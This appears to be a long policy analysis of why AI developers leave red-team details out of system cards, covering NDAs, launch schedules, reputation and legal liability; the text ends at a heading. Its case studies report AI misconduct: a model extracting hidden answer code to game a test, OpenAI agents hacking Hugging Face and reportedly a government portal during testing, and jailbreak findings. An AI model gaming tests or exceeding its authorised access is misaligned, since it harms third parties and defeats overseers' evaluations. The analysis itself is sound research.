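An NDA like the one OpenAI has published restricts the tester. Nothing in the excerpts prevents OpenAI from stating in its system card how many outside experts tested a model, for how long and with which safeguards turned off. The contract can explain why testers don't supply a detail missing from a system card, but not why the developer left it out. Anthropic's agreement with METR is mutual, so Anthropic may have to protect some of METR's secrets too.

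The developer can also waive its own rights. Four companies agreed not to require their approval of the Frontier Risk Report, and Anthropic let METR publish unflattering facts from private correspondence. A developer that could release a detail but uses an NDA to withhold it must have some other reason, perhaps concern about competition, misuse or embarrassment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that developers may worry about embedded evaluators finding improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. A confidentiality clause would keep such findings private as effectively as it protects trade secrets.

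A contract can cause omissions that nobody particularly wanted. By default, a standard NDA bars testers from publishing anything it covers without permission, including harmless facts such as the number of hours they worked. To publish such a fact, a tester has to notice that it would be useful, ask for permission and wait for an answer, perhaps during the week before a launch. The engineers who worked with the tester might agree, but the decision may belong to a legal department that has never considered the question. When METR reviewed the 2025 sabotage report, it needed Anthropic's permission even to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested that version.

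NDAs also make some disclosures possible. Without one, a developer would be less willing to share raw chains of thought or a model without safeguards, and the tester would have less to report. METR thinks it valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. Abolishing NDAs might therefore let testers report more fully on their tests but make those tests less thorough.

Outside testers have to keep some information secret even if the developer would let them publish it. A company that runs the same private questions on every new model would spoil the test by publishing them. Some models also look for the answers. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer to a task. Testers who know how to make a biological weapon may not want their names in a public document. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that outside assessors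 can be especially useful in classified areas, where the government may forbid publication.

In a LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, classifies assessments by whether their conclusions rest on private facts belonging to the company or to the assessor. He puts tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK institute in the assessor group, along with red teaming of the filters meant to prevent misuse. But he thinks the relevant secrets in METR's red teaming of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems are the company's. This is one practitioner's judgment, but it suggests that a waiver from the developer would let testers publish more about some kinds of red teaming than others.

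Testers' own secrets account for only some of the missing fields. A tester can protect its questions and still publish how many it asked, and can describe its staff's qualifications without naming anyone. An NDA is at most a secondary reason for leaving out hours, headcount and level of access, since the developer could publish all three itself.

Comparing METR's own reports is one way to check this. METR evaluated two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, without the company's involvement, and it has evaluated many others in partnership with their developers. If the DeepSeek reports include testing details that the partnership reports leave out, the contracts are probably the reason. If both leave out the same details, that would suggest that METR is protecting its own secrets or doesn't usually report those details.

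## Late, missing and prompted disclosures

If a tight release schedule keeps details out of a red-team report, those details should appear after the release. A developer that ran a test before launch but had no time to write it up can easily add the results a month later. A developer that had no time to run the test would have to run it after launch, when the result could no longer affect the decision to release. If details stay missing, that is therefore strong evidence against a shortage of writing time as the reason, but weaker evidence against a shortage of testing time.

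Dates also bear on reputation. A developer that is protecting its image should publish bad news mainly after outsiders have made silence look worse.

### Three launches in 2025

Critics complained about late, thin or missing reports for several models in 2025. The table gives the dates for three of them.

| Model | Release | Report | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March | A short card on April 16 and a longer report in late June | Testing was complete, and a full report would follow the final version |
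| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | A card last updated on August 20 | None in the card |

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes commitments that Google and other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to publish a report on each major public model more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to include red-team results, which the commitments call "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment".

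On April 2, Google told the two journalists that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". By its own account, Google had found time for at least some of the testing, but it took another two weeks to publish a six-page card.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) listed human red teaming by specialist teams and automated red teaming among the company's tests. The results table covered only other automated evaluations, and Google stated that the figures did not come from red teaming. The table gave the figures only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's safety policies in text fell by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a fall from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the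 card "meager" and "worrisome".

Google wrote in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available. This policy would have delayed the details even if the staff had had time to write them up sooner.

The longer report filled part of the gap. Google's June card contained the chemical and biological test results that Reed and colleagues later scored, and the April card had none. The schedule explanation predicts this. But Google still left out human scores, even though three months was ample time to add them.

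Google took even longer to identify the outside testers. In April, it did not answer Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson then replied that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

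Naming an institute takes one line, so lack of time can't explain why Google took more than four months to do it. Concern for its reputation fits the timing better, since Google gave the name once its silence had become embarrassing. Google may also have needed the institute's agreement. Google's statement gave no results or testing dates, although the lawmakers had asked the company to publish exact timelines for every release.

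### When the explanation is not time

OpenAI declined to write a report on GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier, since its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It did not cite a lack of time. Its argument is consistent with the White House commitments, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but it is less convincing as a reason to say nothing about red teaming. A model that scores lower on science questions may be easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, and customers were going to use GPT-4.1 either way.

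Grok 4 is harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) includes several details that other developers had left out. It reports that the model answered no more than 1% of thousands of harmful requests, which xAI sent in six languages, with and without jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards). xAI removed the safeguards before testing for dangerous knowledge. The card also gives a human expert score of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 60% and 71% for two versions of Grok 4.

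Some of the results were unflattering. Grok 4 gave dishonest answers 43% of the time on a test that pressures models to lie. A company that cared only about protecting its image would be unlikely to volunteer that figure.

However, xAI did not name the tester when it wrote that "third-party testing" had found the model less capable at hacking than a human professional. As with Google, adding the name would have taken a few words, and xAI had had several weeks since launch. A confidentiality agreement is a more plausible reason for the omission than lack of time.

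A late report can also be more complete and still not show how safe the model was at launch. xAI said its results applied to the versions "now available to our customers", and it credited much of the model's good behaviour to instructions that it placed before each conversation. If xAI changed those instructions between July and August, the card describes a safer product than the first customers used.

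Reports published on time can also lack detail. Nolan notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism.

### Too little time to test

These cases mostly concern results that a company had but did not publish promptly. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a different problem at OpenAI. Employees were concerned about the speed of releases and did not have enough time to complete tests properly, according to a one-sentence summary of the story in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

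The employees' complaint is more direct evidence of schedule pressure than any publication date, because employees can know that a test went unfinished. It also fits with the short time that some outside testers have had access. But employees who talk to a newspaper are likely to be the worried ones, and their complaint is about the quality of testing. It doesn't establish that the deadline caused any particular field to be missing from a card.

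In May 2025, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for publishing test scores. It covers harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors and whether a model prioritizes conflicting instructions correctly. OpenAI said that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let the company share results "on an ongoing basis".

OpenAI can now use the hub to publish results that weren't ready when a model launched, so launch schedules are a weaker explanation for missing results from the tests it covers. The hub suits automated tests that OpenAI can repeat on every model. It would be a poor place to describe the experts who attacked one model and how long they spent, because it presents results as tables of scores.

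### Reports that arrive with the model

The largest American developers have since begun to publish more promptly. By November 2025, Google was publishing more detail close to release. It released the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, in the same month as the model card.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their reports on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1, the day Fable 5.1 came out. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day it began offering the model to selected business customers, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

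Google's timing is harder to establish. *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (9to5Google, 2026) reported the announcement on September 30, when access was still restricted. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists October 13 as the date of the card's latest update. The card could have been published with the model and updated later, or published up to 13 days late. The index shows only one date per model, under the heading "Published or updated date", so each update overwrites the original publication date. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it likewise shows June 27, 2025, rather than the disputed date in April.

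Teams still face schedule pressure under same-day publication because the report is now due on the day of the launch. A hurried team that once published late may now publish something incomplete, so corrections are the place to look for the effects of haste.

### What later revisions added

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later. The revision credited CAIS, an outside organization, with contributing to the virology test. It also corrected figures that mislabeled "Fable" as "Mythos", corrected the computing effort reported for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark, and made the spelling consistently American.

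Those look like the mistakes of people assembling a long document in a hurry. The credit to CAIS is a small but clear example that fits the schedule explanation. Readers should know who worked on a test, and the credit was added as soon as someone had time to notice it was missing. Other changes had nothing to do with haste. For example, Anthropic rewrote its description of one set of safeguards because it had changed the safeguards.

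OpenAI's revisions to the Astra card are larger. The card's change log has six entries from September 9 to September 29. Besides the clarifications and the corrected health scores, OpenAI removed a chart it found confusing and added examples of the model reasoning about how a test would grade it. It also reported Astra's results on updated versions of its alignment tests and added appendices on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a set of always-on agents called dots.

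None of the six entries mentions the people who attacked Astra, how many there were or how long they worked. If the original card lacked any of those details, OpenAI did not add them in nearly four weeks of revisions, though it wrote about three other products in that time. This makes it less likely that the team had the numbers and merely ran out of time to write them up. The omission is consistent with poor record-keeping, a belief that readers don't need the numbers, or a decision to withhold them.

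Developers revise reports for many reasons, so counting revisions isn't enough. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' public documents, detected a new version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on September 4. It described changes to the links around the text, where OpenAI had replaced two older safety posts with its overview of Astra. OpenAI had not added any information about how it tested GPT-5.5.

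A fair version of the revision test also has to consider whether a company updates old cards at all. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that the company may update its cards, for example with new evaluations when it improves a model. A company that updates cards when its products change might never return to one just to add something it forgot, because nobody has the job of doing so.

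### Nine Chinese developers

All these examples are hand-picked. Journalists write about a famous company's missing report but seldom about an ordinary report published on time, so the examples can't show how common delays are. They also can't show what Google or xAI would have published with another month before launch. They can rule out lack of time as the reason a particular detail was left out, such as an outside tester's name, but they can't show how much schedules matter across the industry.

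A count of every release avoids the first of these problems. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express gives the main results:

| Published safety information | Releases | Share of 857 |
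|---|---|---|
| A result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 include the 9. Another 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, presumably because the researchers found some safety information about them but no specific result.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, attempts to bypass safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. This definition covers much more than red teaming, so the figure for red-team results alone can be no higher than 3.6%.

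The low figure partly reflects what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. It listed 741 product models and 116 research models, and did not apply a flagship model's result to smaller or later versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then released ten variants would score one out of eleven. Companies also name and divide their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

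Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared after launch, which gives some support to the schedule explanation. But 826 releases had no specific result at all, and a launch deadline can't by itself explain why some of them still had none years after release.

Permanent time pressure might explain why missing results never appear in later revisions of a report. The nine companies averaged about 17 releases a year each, or roughly one every three weeks, although they probably issued many of the variants together. A team working at that pace may always have a new model to deal with and never go back to the last one. In that case, the results' absence from later revisions would wrongly count against the explanation that tight schedules caused the omissions.

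SemiAnalysis also warned that its failure to find a result does not prove that nobody ran a test. Baptista makes the same point in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, noting that the firm measured public disclosure, not private testing. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but SemiAnalysis did not count such statements as results.

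ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute that has reported most of its results without naming the models. In July 2025 the institute released its evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine of them medium-risk. Anonymous reporting lets the public learn that several models had problems but not which ones, which protects each company's reputation.

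The count has no comparable figures for American companies, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than others. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do.

### An incident that became public from outside

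Accidents during testing offer another way to study how reputation affects disclosure, because a company may have to decide whether to reveal something no outsider has noticed. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. The early dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

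| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |
| September 3 | OpenAI refers to the incident in its card for GPT-6 Astra |
| September 9 | OpenAI adds an explanation of how one of Astra's alignment tests relates to the incident |

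Outsiders therefore knew about the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. From then on, OpenAI could have tried to hide its responsibility but not the attack. The full report came out 37 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

The order of events fits the reputational explanation and an honest investigation equally well. OpenAI had to reconstruct what a large number of agents had done, and it brought in outside organizations, whose work also took time. It also had legal reasons to be careful, since official inquiries followed.

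OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that after the incident it introduced strict controls on training and evaluation to address weaknesses the attack had exposed. The most damaging facts were already public by then, so mentioning the incident did OpenAI little harm and let it describe the fixes.

A better test would use incidents that only the developer knew about. If companies published those as readily as incidents their victims had already announced, reputation would seem a weak motive for withholding information. But researchers can study only the incidents that came out, not those that companies successfully concealed, and the known cases will tend to make companies look either commendably open or as if they had no choice.

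The Indian Express also reports that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health portal. Here too, the affected government made a public statement. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach without knowing when the company discovered it.

### A government exercise that stayed unpublished

One well-documented red-team report went unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure, which is not among the usual seven reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, describes an exercise that NIST ran in October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organization. About 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Virginia attacking four systems, including Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's avatar generator. They found 139 new ways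 around the systems' safeguards.

NIST had a completed report but never published it. Sources told WIRED that the agency held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. The political explanation comes only from WIRED's unnamed sources, and NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

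Lack of time can't explain why the report was withheld, because it was already finished. It may have been withheld to protect the tested companies, since their representatives attended the exercise, but The Decoder does not report that any of them objected. Fear of helping attackers might justify removing the details of the 139 methods, but not withholding the whole report, including the number of testers and the lessons about testing. One of those lessons was that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to be useful.

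The people involved disagree about what the political problem was. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction than in harms such as disinformation.

The employee who told Reuel and colleagues about downplaying bias suggested that political pressure could also affect a developer's reports. A developer that wants government contracts or favourable regulation might leave out a whole category of red-team findings, even if the results were good.

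In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of red teaming. It also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework the testers had used.

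## Lawsuits, regulators and legal advice

A developer also has to consider that others might use its red-team results against it in court. It might therefore leave a failure out of a system card, or not record the failure at all.

### From a test result to a court case

Suppose red teamers get a chatbot to encourage self-harm in 30 of 100 long conversations. The developer releases the model without fixing the problem, and a user later comes to harm. A dated record of the test would show that the developer knew about the danger before release. It would support a negligence claim if a reasonable company would have fixed the problem or delayed the launch, and a failure-to-warn claim if the developer had not told users about the danger. If the developer had advertised the chatbot as safe, the user's lawyers could show a jury the advertisement and the test result together.

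Even with this result, the lawyers would have to show that this weakness caused the harm, and the developer could argue that a deliberately hostile test shows little about ordinary use.

A result left out of the system card is still in the company's files. Once a US lawsuit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. But lawyers have to write the complaint, the document that starts the suit, before discovery begins, so they rely heavily on public information. A detailed card can therefore help someone start a case, while internal records matter more later. Fear of lawsuits gives a developer some reason to publish less, but a stronger reason to keep fewer written records.

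### How one family used OpenAI's safety documents

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI after he died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT at length about his suicidal thoughts. The complaint contains the family's allegations, not a court's findings.

The family relied partly on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published nearly four months after Adam's death. According to the complaint, the card showed that GPT-4o, the model he had used, scored 100% on a self-harm category when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely with isolated questions, and so concealed the danger.

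OpenAI could have published GPT-5's results on the harder test without the older model's score. That score was useful to readers, but it also gave the family a precise figure to use in court. A lawyer who read the complaint might well advise a developer to leave such comparisons out of its next card. But the family also argues that the earlier single-prompt tests made the model look safer than it was, so reporting less would not have removed the legal risk.

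The 73.5% figure doesn't prove that OpenAI knew about the problem before Adam died, since the card came out later. But the family says California law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" when they made and distributed the product. Under that rule, a developer can't protect itself simply by not testing, and a later test may help show that a danger was knowable, because the developer could have run the same test earlier.

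The family used several other kinds of safety information:

| Information | How the family used it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave | To argue that the rules conflicted, because the model had to refuse self-harm requests but also assume good intentions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks | To argue that the company had neglected its own testing standards |
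| The accuracy of OpenAI's moderation software, up to 99.8% for self-harm content | To argue that the company could detect the danger and should have ended the conversations |
| Employees' statements about the launch of GPT-4o | To argue that the company had rushed its safety testing |

The moderation figure shows that even a good result can cause legal trouble, because it suggests that a safer product was possible. A developer that omitted only bad results from its reports would still face this argument.

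The family also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. If a system card had stated that the red teamers had only a week, the family could have quoted it. The length of testing is of little use to a criminal or a competitor, but it could matter a great deal in a negligence case. Liability may therefore help explain why developers omit it, at least when testing was short, since long and careful testing would help the defence.

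Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* that the family later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI repeatedly relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions on discussing suicide. Their side expects to prove that the company did so knowing that people would die. A public system card is unlikely to prove that, so the family would probably need internal messages or test records.

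### Why silence is also risky

A developer that hides a known danger strengthens failure-to-warn claims against it. The Raine family argues that adequate warnings would have let Adam's parents prevent or monitor his use of ChatGPT. Publishing a weakness could help a developer defend against such a claim, although a sentence deep in a technical report may help little if the people at risk would never read it.

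A system card can also serve as evidence for the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about whether OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its published card described the testing behind its decision. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the card. The accusation was not a lawsuit, so no judge weighed the card as evidence, but OpenAI's reply would have been weaker if it had published nothing.

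The California law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen warns developers against excessive redaction but expects their legal teams to assess which test results they can safely withhold, which would give lawyers a role in deciding what goes into the report.

Promises made before a test can create legal risk. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and people rarely agree on what that is for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling although there is no consensus on what that is. Without an outside standard, plaintiffs can hold a developer to its own, as the Raine family did with the Preparedness Framework. This gives developers a legal reason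 not to publish in advance which test results would make them delay a release.

### Red teaming under legal privilege

Some lawyers offer a way to test a model while keeping the records out of court. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

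Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, who worked at the law firm Luminos.Law, explain how to apply legal privilege to red teaming in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. They recommend that companies run two separate exercises with different teams. One team tests the product's general performance. The other works under outside lawyers and looks for specific legal problems, such as biased hiring decisions or copied text. The second team's contract and reports should refer throughout to legal risks, and only employees who need the findings should see them. The two-team approach is modeled on a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, in which the court protected the lawyers' investigation because Target had run a separate one for business purposes.

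This arrangement discourages publication. If a company discloses even a summary of a privileged report, it may lose protection for the underlying findings. The risk is greater if it reveals the favourable results and withholds the rest. Eichen and colleagues therefore advise that it is safest to disclose nothing from the exercise to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure minimal and general. A developer that followed this advice might leave a red-team exercise out of its system card or mention it in one vague sentence. The employees who wrote the card might not have seen the results.

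The article is direct evidence that lawyers have told companies to leave red-team findings out of public reports. It doesn't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google took the advice, and it is addressed to companies that only build AI into their products as well as those that develop models.

Privilege would also be hard to claim for much of what a system card covers. Eichen and colleagues point out that courts don't protect routine business work just because a lawyer was involved. A developer that red-teams every model before release would have trouble arguing that it did so mainly to get legal advice. The consultancy ITLawCo, in *Securing AI with red teaming*, suggests labelling the findings as privileged, but the label would not protect them if a court decided that the work had a business purpose. Eichen and colleagues said that no court had yet ruled directly on privilege for AI red teaming.

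The argument for privilege is more plausible when lawyers design the test. In *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper promotes a method that bases the attacks on laws and regulations. Even then, privilege protects the report but not the facts in it, so an opposing lawyer could still ask an employee under oath what the model did during the test.

### What happened to reports on data breaches

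The best evidence that legal advice changes what companies write comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how hackers got in. In each 30- to 60-minute interview, one researcher asked questions while another took notes. They didn't record the interviews because early discussions suggested that people would refuse or be uncomfortable. They later sent a summary of the findings to all the interviewees and made minor corrections.

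All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report on a breach. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups".

Several lawyers linked the change to two court rulings, involving the bank Capital One in 2020 and the company Rutter's in 2021, which made lawyers less confident that they could keep these reports from plaintiffs. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. That is only one person's estimate, but other lawyers also said they had stopped asking for reports because of the ruling. These accounts are much stronger evidence than a general complaint about lawsuits, because the lawyers identified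 a specific legal change and described what they did differently.

The existing reports were a biased sample because some lawyers were more willing to ask for one when the company's security had been good, and less willing when the investigation had found serious negligence or a lawsuit seemed likely. Lawyers also edited the wording. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and an investigator recalled arguing for two or three days about whether to call a server vulnerable.

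Some lawyers especially disliked written recommendations. If an investigator recommended nine improvements and the client made only three, a plaintiff could later blame the client for not making the other six. The same worry could affect red-team reports, since the Japanese and American guidance discussed earlier calls for them to link findings to repairs. If a developer published every proposed repair, the list would include any it had not made.

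### How closely red teaming resembles a breach investigation

Penetration tests, in which a company pays people to try to break into its systems, are more like red teaming than investigations after a breach are. Schwarcz and colleagues found more mixed views about penetration tests. Most lawyers thought the records would be hard to protect in court. Several tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, and one responded to a terrible result by telling the testers to leave their report in draft. But most interviewees thought fear of lawsuits seldom stopped companies from testing, because the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk.

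This suggests that liability is more likely to make AI developers soften or remove descriptions of serious failures than to stop them from red teaming. It could also leave the writers of a system card with a weaker internal record. The study doesn't show this directly, because breach reports are usually private and the researchers did not ask what companies would publish.

AI developers would also find it harder to manage without written records. Engineers can't easily train a model to resist thousands of attack prompts that someone only described in a meeting. A breach investigator made a similar point about giving a client a list of 7,000 network addresses. The law firm CMS explains in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* that in the European Union, developers of the largest general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing.

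Lawyers probably also have more control over breach investigations than over red teaming. Insurers often send a company straight to a law firm after an attack, and some interviewees thought that law firms exaggerated the need for privilege in order to stay in charge. A safety team normally runs red teaming as part of developing a model, but lawyers may have more influence over the system card because it is a public statement by the company. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' own general counsel, who would be among the people most likely to review a system card.

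For AI developers, most of the argument about liability is still conjecture. The idea that they hold back risk results to avoid lawsuits appears in the 2025 transparency index, but one of the index's main conclusions makes it less persuasive. Wan and colleagues attribute the large differences between companies mostly to how much priority each gives to transparency, not to industry-wide pressures. Fear of American courts should affect IBM and Midjourney alike, yet their scores are far apart. US companies also scored slightly higher than foreign ones, but this is weak evidence because most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, and foreign companies can also be sued in the United States.

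Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* makes a theoretical case for the liability explanation. In an algorithmic impact assessment, the creator of an automated system studies and documents the system's possible harms before using it. Selbst expects companies' wish to avoid liability to weaken these assessments, at least at first, but thinks the documents could still help policymakers. He bases this on research about how organizations respond to regulation and did not measure what companies left out.

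### The FTC inquiry

Walker (2026) reported on September 30, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas, or legal demands for information (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

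The subpoenas ask for marketing materials and for documents about incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use these to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and that the inquiry covers misleading claims about safety.

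The FTC can also demand unpublished records, so the inquiry gives companies more reason to make modest public claims than to leave out details. It may also make employees more careful about what they write internally. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct AI agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack. Under that rule, a red-team log could be evidence of how the developer caused the harm, as well as of what it knew.

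State governments have added to the pressure. Florida sued OpenAI earlier in 2026 (RTTNews, *Florida Takes Legal Action Against OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026), and eight state attorneys general filed a consumer protection suit the day before news of the subpoenas broke.

These cases are too recent to show whether they have changed what developers publish. OpenAI was still adding to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 29, the day before Walker's report, so later cards could be compared with that one. If OpenAI began to describe failures more vaguely, legal risk could be a reason, but so could the bad publicity that came at the same time.

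### Duties to shareholders

Investors can also sue publicly traded companies. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes several suits in which investors accused companies of presenting AI problems as hypothetical after they had already happened. In one, the company allegedly promoted an AI advertising platform as a seamless upgrade without disclosing serious problems with its rollout. A publicly traded AI developer could face a similar claim if it told investors that its safeguards "might" fail when its red teamers had already broken them.

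Shareholders sued CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI companies, in January 2026 over construction delays. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports that a site developer had allegedly begun to flag the delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast. Investors' lawyers could similarly use a dated red-team finding to show how long a company had known about a problem before disclosing it.

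Neither case involves safety testing, so the two show only how a claim against an AI developer might work. The cases could soon matter more to OpenAI, which was reportedly preparing for a possible public offering when Florida sued it.

Securities law might not make system cards less detailed. An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, advises companies to limit claims about their current technology to what the data support and to disclose important uncertainties. A developer following this advice in a red-team report would have reason to state the test conditions and the margin of error. It might cut a sentence praising its "extensive testing" but keep the figures.

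### Protecting results that developers publish

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for data breaches. They would keep the records of a company's response confidential whether or not a lawyer directed the work, and restrict the use of later repairs as evidence against the company. In return, the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis about the attack. Investigators could then write frank reports, and victims and regulators would still get some of the information they need.

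US law already has narrower protections for cybersecurity. Under a 2015 law, companies can share information with certain industry organizations without losing privilege. A 2022 law gives similar protection to incident reports that critical infrastructure operators must send to the government. Outside these protections, courts disagree about whether a company that shows privileged material to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

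A similar rule for red teaming would let a developer show its full results to a government AI institute with less fear of lawsuits. The institute could then supply the attestation that STREAM accepts in place of sensitive details. But the rule would not protect anything the developer published in its system card.

To encourage publication, lawmakers could instead stop plaintiffs from using published red-team results as proof of fault. They would have to limit this protection to published results, because protecting unpublished records too would remove much of the incentive to publish. A serious drawback is that plaintiffs would lose evidence. The Raine family, for example, might have been unable to use the GPT-4o scores from OpenAI's card. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose a minimum set of facts that plaintiffs could still use.

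A trial of such a rule would also test the liability explanation. If developers withhold serious failures because they fear liability, the rule should lead them to publish more of those failures. If they still left out harmless details such as the number of testers, those omissions would need a different explanation.

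## What changed when disclosure was requested, required or given a template

Since 2023, researchers have asked AI companies to fill in a standard form, California has required some reporting, and several groups have written templates. Each change gives rough evidence about why developers leave information out. A company that supplies a missing detail as soon as someone asks probably had no strong reason to keep it secret. If a company still omits a detail that a template includes, not knowing what readers want is a poor explanation for the omission.

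### A form and a request

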